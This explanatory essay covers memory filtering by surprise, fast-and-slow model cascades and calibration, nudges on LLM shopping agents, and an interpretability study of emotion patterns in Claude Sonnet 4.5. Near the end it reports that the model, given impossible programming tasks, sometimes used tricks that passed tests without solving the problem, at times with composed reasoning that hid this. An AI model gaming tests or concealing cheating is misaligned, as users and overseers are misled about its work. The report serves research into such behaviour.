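Surprise does not reflect what is at stake, so emotion adds information if it does. A string of random letters is very surprising and worthless. But some important facts are neither surprising nor emotional. A chatbot should never forget that a user is allergic to peanuts, even if the user mentions it calmly. Many of the facts LUFY's users wanted it to remember, such as their home town, are also unsurprising and unemotional, which may be why LUFY answered fewer questions. A filter would keep the allergy if it estimated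 how often each fact would be needed and how bad it would be not to have it. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, recommends recording each memory's source, time, scope and confidence as well as how surprising it was, and warns against taking the comparison with human memory too far.

Evolution may have built information about what is at stake into animals' feelings. An essay in Asterisk magazine explains Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning part and a mostly inborn "steering" part, which has quick detectors for motion, faces and threats. These detectors trigger reflexes and supply the signals from which the rest of the brain learns. Other circuits learn to predict the inborn reactions, so a person can come to feel shame at a mistake in front of an admired colleague at an academic conference, even though evolution built in no reaction to that specific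 situation.

The essay says that the details of the theory are far from validated. If the theory is roughly right, a crude signal can train a better one, and a single scale from bad to good is not enough. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of its internal state and send signals to different parts of its learning centre. A machine inherits no such system, and labelling its prediction error an emotion doesn't give it one. Its designers have to specify what matters or let the machine learn it from consequences.

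### Noise that nobody can learn

Screening by surprise has a well-known failure. If an agent exploring a maze gets a reward for whatever it can't predict, it may stop at a television that shows random pictures and watch indefinitely, because it can never predict the next picture. Prioritised replay has the same weakness. If a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so experiences with the lever keep a high priority even after there is nothing left to learn from them.

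One remedy is to measure learning progress instead of error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version of this in 1991. The learner studies something for a while and compares its errors before and after:

| Material | Error before | Error after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Multiplication tables it already knows | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The grammar of a new language | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

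A learner guided by surprise would study the random digits, while one guided by progress would study the grammar. But a learner has to study something before it can measure progress, so progress takes more effort to measure than surprise. The learner also can't use progress to tell noise from material that is too hard for now. A child who makes no progress with algebra may make some after a year of arithmetic, so the learner should try such material again later.

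Sören Mindermann and colleagues found a cheaper approach in 2022 for training on labelled data. They first trained a small reference model on a separate set of examples, and then scored each new example by

score = error of the model in training − error of the reference model

Both models make a large error on a photograph of a shirt labeled "shoe", so it gets a low score. An example that the main model already handles well also gets a low score. Examples that the reference model gets right and the main model doesn't yet are probably learnable, so they get high scores. On a million clothing pictures from the web, many of them mislabeled, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and produced a slightly more accurate model. That figure doesn't count the computation spent on scoring.

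### Mistakes the learner never sees

The other failure is harder to notice because a learner that discards an input usually can't find out whether it should have kept it, just as a manager never learns how rejected applicants would have done. If the filter for web pages gives low scores to jokes and informal conversation, a company may discover much later that its model is bad at both, and it won't be able to find the cause in the remaining data. Retraining the filter on the pages that passed would make it more confident in the same mistakes.

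Prioritised replay can go wrong in a similar way even though it discards nothing at first. The agent updates an experience's priority only when it replays that experience. An experience that once had a small error may therefore wait a very long time to be replayed, even if the agent's predictions have changed so much that the error would now be large.

Gain times need doesn't solve this problem, because Mattar and Daw assume that the animal already knows its world. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, give the example of an agent choosing between two options. One is known to pay off 51 percent of the time, while the other is untested and the agent's best guess is 50 percent. The original rule favours the known option and leaves out what the agent might learn from trying the other.

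Suppose the untested option is equally likely to pay off 20 or 80 percent of the time, and one trial would reveal which. Half the time, the agent would discover an option worth 0.8, and otherwise it would return to the one worth 0.51. Its average from then on would be (0.8 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.655, so giving up 0.01 on one trial gains 0.145 on every later one. Antonov and Dayan add such discoveries to the calculation of gain and need by treating the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. Planning over all possible beliefs quickly becomes unmanageable, so their agent looks only a few steps ahead.

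A simpler remedy is to let some rejected inputs through at random. Suppose a filter rejects 90,000 of 100,000 pages, and someone examines a random 900 of the rejected pages. If 45 are valuable, then about 5 percent of all the rejected pages are, or roughly 4,500. The designers can then lower the threshold or retrain the filter on the 45 it missed, giving each a weight of 100 because it represents about 100 rejected pages. The sample has to be random because people who examine only the rejected pages that look promising are applying a second filter, which may miss the same valuable pages as the first.

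Random checks work less well for rare, serious mistakes. If only ten of the 90,000 rejected pages matter, a sample of 900 will probably contain none of them. Checking is also riskier when letting something through could do harm, as when a bank lends to people it expects to default. People who avoid all dogs after a bite can check more safely by starting with a small, elderly dog.

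## Fast screens and slow reasoning in language models

A bank runs a cascade when it scores every loan application with a simple formula and sends only the doubtful ones to a loan officer. Engineers now build cascades out of AI models and often call the quick stage System 1 and the slow stage System 2. But AI researchers use these labels inconsistently, so the same model can be System 1 in one paper and System 2 in another.

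### Conflicting labels

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it runs the text so far through its network once. If a user wants an answer straight away, the model gives it in the first few tokens. The model can also write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school problem in which 16 people share four trays of two dozen cookies each. A model that first writes "4 × 24 = 96" only has to divide 96 by 16 in the next step. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed a model worked examples with steps like these, and its score on a set of school problems rose from 16 to 47 percent.

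In language models, System 1 most commonly means the immediate answer and System 2 the long chain of reasoning. This usage keeps an important part of the psychological definition, because the written steps hold partial results, as working memory does. But a person's working memory is small, while a model's written steps can run to thousands of words. People also start deliberating without being told to. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that how much a language model reasons typically depends on its training and on a setting the user can change.

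*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, October 2026) defines the two systems differently. Its System 1 models give a decision directly, such as a category or a probability, usually after a single pass through the network. All token-by-token generation counts as System 2, however short the reply. A spam filter is therefore System 1, while a chatbot that replies "spam" is System 2. This definition keeps the speed of System 1 and something like its autonomy, since the filter runs to the end without further control once an email arrives. But it also counts as System 2 a good deal that has little to do with deliberation. People also speak one word at a time, and they can say "nice to meet you" without deliberating.

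The line is also less sharp in practice than the definition suggests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an engineer can read off the probability of "yes" after one pass. Roitman argues that language models are a wasteful way to get a probability, because one would have to ask the same question 385 times to estimate the chance of a "yes" to within five percentage points. His arithmetic is right, but reading the probability directly makes the repetition unnecessary. He accepts that the token probabilities exist but objects that they are often inaccurate. He also describes a test in which researchers used them to compare a language model with a specialised decision model on 37 sets of problems. The decision model led on 27, and none of the language model's nine leads was statistically clear. The specialised model may well be better at such decisions, but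 the language model made them without writing at length.

A third use depends on how a model learns. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, call language models "System 1 machines by design", because they learn statistical associations from large amounts of text. This is close to James's trains of images. It makes a long chain of reasoning the product of a System 1 machine, though Abramski and colleagues leave open whether real deliberation could emerge from one. The three uses sort the same models like this:

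| Basis of the label | Single-pass classifier | Immediate answer from a language model | Long chain from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | System 1 | System 1 | System 2 |
| Form of output | System 1 | System 2 | System 2 |
| Way of learning | System 1 | System 1 | System 1 |

Any of these could be a useful classification, but evidence about one doesn't carry over to another. For example, the finding that written steps help with school problems doesn't show whether a single-pass classifier can pick out urgent emails. An engineer building an email system would find it more useful to know what resources each stage uses and which mistakes it makes.

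### What a cascade costs and what it misses

In the simplest cascade, a fast screen handles every input and passes some of them on to a slow stage. If *r* is the share that it passes on, then

average cost = *c*(fast) + *r* × *c*(slow)

where the two *c*'s are the costs of running each stage once. Suppose a manufacturer gets 100,000 messages from customers, and 1,000 of them report a dangerous fault. The screen costs 1 unit per message, the slow stage costs 100, and the screen passes on 5 percent. The average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units, compared with 100 for sending every message to the slow stage. (Roitman's formula leaves out the cost of screening the messages that go on to the slow stage, which would make the average 5.95.)

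Suppose the screen catches 95 percent of the fault reports, and the slow stage recognises 99 percent of those it receives. The screen passes on 950 of the 1,000 reports and the slow stage recognises about 940 of them, so the cascade catches about 94 percent. A perfect slow stage would raise this only to 95 percent, because it would still never receive the other 50 reports. If the screen caught 99 percent and the slow stage stayed at 99 percent, the cascade would catch 98 percent. A company that wants to miss fewer reports should therefore usually improve the screen first.

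Engineers can usually make a fast screen catch more of what it is looking for by letting it send more inputs on to slow reasoning. The settings in this table are made up, but the pattern is typical.

| Screen passes on | Screen catches | Cascade catches | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 84% | 3 |
| 5% | 95% | 94% | 6 |
| 15% | 99% | 98% | 16 |
| Everything (no screen) | – | 99% | 100 |

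At the 5 percent setting, 4,050 of the 5,000 messages that reach the slow stage are false alarms, and checking them takes about two-thirds of the total budget. That may still be justified, for the same reason that people put up with a smoke detector that reacts to toast. Moving from 5 to 15 percent would use another million units and catch about 40 more reports, so it is worthwhile if each missed report does more than about 25,000 units of harm.

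The multiplication also assumes that the 99 percent applies to the reports that reach the slow stage. The slow stage may do better on these than on fault reports in general, since a screen tends to pass on the obvious ones. The manufacturer should therefore measure the whole cascade as well as each stage.

### Trusting the screen's confidence

In another kind of cascade, the fast stage gives the final answer when it is confident and passes only the uncertain cases to a slower stage. A help desk might use one to send messages to the right department. Because the fast stage's confidence determines when the system switches to slow reasoning, it has to be low for the messages that need more thought.

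This works only if the fast stage is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the messages it assigns to a department with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent should belong there. Suppose it handles 80 of every 100 messages itself, each with 95 percent confidence. If it is calibrated, about four of the 80 will go to the wrong department. If only 80 percent of these answers are correct, 16 will, and the fast stage won't pass them to the slow stage for correction because its confidence was so high.

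Calibration matters less if engineers only want to pass on the highest-scoring 5 percent of messages, since that depends only on the order of the scores. But they need accurate probabilities to work out whether 5 percent is the right share. If missing a fault report is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the threshold is 1 percent, as it was for the creak on the stairs. If messages that the screen scores at half a percent are really fault reports 3 percent of the time, a manufacturer that trusts the scores will throw away messages that the slow stage should have read.

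A calibrated screen can still be useless. Roitman gives the example of a filter that assigns every email a 60 percent chance of being spam when 60 percent of emails are spam. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish one email from another. A good screen also has to give some inputs a high probability and others a low one.

Overconfidence is often easy to correct. One method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, which engineers choose using examples with known answers. In a choice between two options, a raw score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98 percent, and dividing the score by 2 lowers the probability to 88 percent. The model's confidence then matches its accuracy more closely, but the order of the scores stays the same, so the model is no better at telling cases apart.

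Two studies that Roitman describes show how much this matters. Both used a fast model to judge answers written by other AI models, with a language model as the slow stage. In the first, by Li and colleagues, the cascade cut costs by 70 to 80 percent and lost less than 2 percent in accuracy. In the second, by Nandakishore, the fast model's confidence was too high by up to 40 percentage points. Dividing its scores by about 20 reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to roughly six points or less. But a score that had meant 98 percent confidence then meant only 55 percent, and on some tests the fast model was no better than guessing. To meet the study's accuracy standard, the cascade had to send at least 92 percent of cases to the slow model, so it saved very little.

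A slow stage also can't help much if it makes the same mistakes as the fast one. Rao and Callison-Burch, whose study Roitman also reports, looked at the cases where a fast judge was most confidently wrong. Language models gave the same wrong verdict about 96 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. Even with the best possible thresholds, a cascade was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The result would be less worrying if the models were right and the human verdict wrong in some of these cases, which is possible. It is still a reason to check whether two stages fail on the same inputs before running both.

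### When the inputs change

A screen that was well calibrated last year may not be now. Suppose that 20 percent of the help desk's messages used to be about billing, and that a price rise has increased this to 35 percent. If the billing messages look the same as before and there are simply more of them, the screen's probabilities will all be too low. Roitman calculates the effect of a change of this size:

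| Screen's probability | Correct probability after the change |
|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 40% | 59% |
| 60% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% |

The correction multiplies the odds by (35/65) ÷ (20/80), or about 2.15. A message with a probability of 20 percent has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.15 gives odds of 0.54, or a probability of 35 percent.

This kind of change is easy to miss because the order of the messages stays the same and accuracy may fall only a little. It is also fairly easy to fix, since engineers only need to find out the new share of billing messages. Roitman cites a study in which as few as 50 labelled examples restored most of the lost calibration. But with a sample that small, if the true share is 35 percent, the sample share could easily be anywhere from 22 to 48 percent. The sample must also be drawn at random from all the messages, or it will miss errors in the same way as a filter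 that gets no feedback on what it rejects.

Multiplying the odds doesn't help if the messages change. Customers might start asking about a new subscription in words that were rare in the screen's training data, and the screen might confidently send them to the wrong department. Ideally, unfamiliar messages would get low confidence and go to the slow stage. But Roitman's open questions include which signals, other than low confidence, reliably show that an input is unlike anything in the training data.

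### Reasoning and nudges

If a long chain of reasoning resembles deliberation, it might protect a model from influences that work on people's intuitions. Halimeh and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 3,600 software agents in a simulated online grocery shop. The agents ran on six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as bread and coffee, for a total of 21,600 choices.

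A third of the agents saw the products with no nudge. For another third, the shop had already selected one product in each category. The rest saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. In each group, half the agents had reasoning switched off and half had it set to high. The experimenters varied which product they nudged agents towards, so that agents would pick it about half the time if the nudges had no effect.

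| Condition | Chose the nudged product, reasoning off | Chose the nudged product, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They classify preselection as a nudge that works on System 1, because accepting it takes no thought, and the label as one that works on System 2, because it provides information to think about. They conclude that reasoning changes which nudges affect agents but doesn't make agents more robust.

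The label is a poor test of robustness, though. The agents were told to pick the products they preferred, and they knew little about them beyond a picture and a short description, so choosing the one that satisfied more customers seems sensible. An increase from 96 to 98 percent may therefore mean that the agents made slightly better use of relevant information. Preselection is a better test because it is weak evidence of quality, and reasoning did help there, roughly halving the odds that the agents accepted the shop's choice.

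The agents with reasoning switched off also pose a problem for the dual-process interpretation. If the label worked only through deliberation, they should mostly have ignored it, but they followed it 96 percent of the time. That prediction relies on the exclusivity assumption, here applied to machines. These agents probably weren't purely intuitive either, since they still had to read pages and navigate the shop over several steps. In a separate check, they counted the letters in words correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for agents with reasoning set to high. The setting therefore affects performance on a task that requires steps, but it doesn't cleanly separate two kinds of thinking.

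The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. With reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went from accepting the preselected product 84 percent of the time to 48 percent, the rate expected if preselection had no effect. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4-mini went from following the label 91 percent of the time to 99 percent. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted that larger and smaller models would respond differently, and they treat this result as tentative.

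### Stereotypes in networks of words

In April 2026, Abramski and colleagues tested the analogy through memory. They assumed that System 1 relies on associations and System 2 on more structured knowledge, such as definitions and categories, so they built three networks of words, one each for associations, definitions and categories. In the association network, "doctor" is linked to the first words people think of when they read it, such as "sick" and "cure". In the definition network it is linked to the words in its definition, and in the category network to synonyms, opposites, and broader or narrower terms. They built the same three kinds of network from the answers of two fairly small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

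To measure gender stereotypes, the researchers simulated how thinking of one word brings others to mind. They activated a word such as "man" or "woman", let the activation spread along the links between words, and compared how much of it reached words such as "nurse" and "engineer". In the human networks, stereotypes were strongest among the associations and weaker in the definitions and categories. This held for all four topics, including professions and personality traits. The language models showed no consistent pattern.

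The models' answers also tended to mix up categories and associations. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has no opposite, the models were likely to output something like "table". As a result, their association and category networks overlapped so much that merging them lost little information, while the three human networks remained distinct.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference work, and not from people who had stopped to think. A dictionary's entry for "nurse" leaves out gender because its editors know what belongs in a definition. The language models generated all their definitions and categories in response to prompts, and different prompts might have produced different networks. It would be fairer to give ordinary people the same prompts, such as asking for the opposite of "chair". The study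 gives good evidence that definitions contain fewer stereotypes than associations do, but it doesn't show that deliberation removes stereotypes in people or fails to remove them in machines.

### One process for short and long chains

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (March 2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues proposed that people decide what to do by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In their view, an intuition is a short completion, and deliberation is a long series of completions by the same network. Someone who reads the bat-and-ball problem may continue it directly with "10 cents", or may continue with "let's think about this step by step", write down two equations, and reach the correct answer, 5 cents.

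The theory explains several findings that psychologists use to support two systems. Remembering digits disrupts deliberation because the digits take up part of the small workspace where each step has to appear, while a short completion is over before this matters much. Practice can turn a long chain of steps into a short one. People feel doubt when several continuations are about equally likely, and they have learned the habit of deliberating in response. This is close to the view that System 2 is a virtual system running on the same machinery as System 1. It also suggests a solution to the switching puzzle, since the probabilities are available before any deliberation and are spread out both when two answers compete and when no answer stands out.

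A longer chain of reasoning isn't always better. Leibo and colleagues discuss experiments by Dan Kahan and others in which people interpreted an easily misread table of results. When the table was about gun control, people tended to misread it in favour of their own politics, and being good with numbers could make this worse. In the theory, a person's first commitment becomes part of the pattern that every later step continues. Someone who computes an unwelcome ratio may then find a reason to dismiss it, and a skilled reasoner can find a more sophisticated reason.

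Leibo and colleagues proposed their theory to explain people, and they did not test it with an experiment. It mostly accounts for results that dual-process theorists can also explain, and Leibo and colleagues prefer it to rival theories partly because it is simpler. In a language model, one network can produce both an immediate answer and a long chain of reasoning. This refutes the argument that there must be two systems because a single mechanism couldn't do both, but it doesn't show that the human brain uses a single mechanism.

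### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the systems described so far, the fast part produces an answer or a score. In people, quick feelings may also classify situations, and a study from the AI company Anthropic found signals inside a language model that serve some of the same function. The study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026), examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the company's leading models.

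The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the activity in its network. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all of them, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion. They also removed components common in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly each pattern was present while the model processed anything else.

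To test whether such a pattern responds to more than emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user says they have taken a given dose of Tylenol for back pain. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the dose rose to a life-threatening level. The researchers measured both patterns just before the model began its reply. Because only the number changed, these patterns must depend on what it means in context, or at least on its size. The patterns also responded to messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose phone is dying while someone breaks into their flat.

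To examine whether the patterns affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They summarised the choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, putting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" pattern, the higher it tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" pattern the correlation was −0.74.

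These correlations don't show that the patterns influence the choices. Fraud is a hostile activity, and the model's training discourages it from helping with fraud, so the "hostile" pattern would accompany a low score even if it didn't influence the choice. The researchers tested for influence by steering the model, which means adding a pattern to the network's internal activations. They did this while the model read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. These are large effects, since on the usual Elo scale a player with a 212-point lead should score about 77 percent against their opponent, and one with a 303-point lead about 85 percent. Across the 35 emotions the researchers tested, patterns with stronger correlations also tended to have larger steering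 effects.

The steering results are good evidence that the patterns can change the model's choices, but weaker evidence of how they do so. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model reads about putting data into tables might work like inserting the word "blissful" into the description, so that the model compares a different activity, or it might make the same activity more attractive. The Elo scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

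The patterns also affected longer tasks. Anthropic describes programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and faded once the trick had worked. Adding this pattern made cheating more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. Sometimes the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a reader could not have detected the pattern from the text.

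These findings fit part of the idea that feelings act as context classifiers. The signals are learned, depend on the situation the text describes, and alter behaviour. They are also more specific than a scale from good to bad, since there are separate patterns for "afraid", "angry" and "guilty". The patterns come mostly from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict largely human-written text. A model that represents a customer's anger can more accurately predict what the customer will write next. Later training strengthened the activation of some patterns, such as "broody" and "reflective", and weakened that of others, such as "enthusiastic".

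The comparison with human feelings has limits. A person who hears a creak on the stairs may stay on alert for an hour, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters for the text at that point, which may be a story character's, and change as the text moves on. The model may still keep track of an emotion by looking back at earlier text.

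Sofroniew and colleagues also don't claim that the model experiences anything. They say that the same method could find patterns for many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness, which don't readily apply to a language model. Finding a pattern for "afraid" therefore doesn't show that the model feels fear.

There is also no evidence that these signals form a separate fast system. They occur in the same network that writes the model's reasoning, and they are active while it reasons at length. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the model to review a contract but forgets to attach it, and the "surprised" pattern jumps partway through the written reasoning, when the model detects that the document is missing. The published results also don't suggest that the signals save computation the way a screen does, by keeping most inputs from reaching the slow stage.
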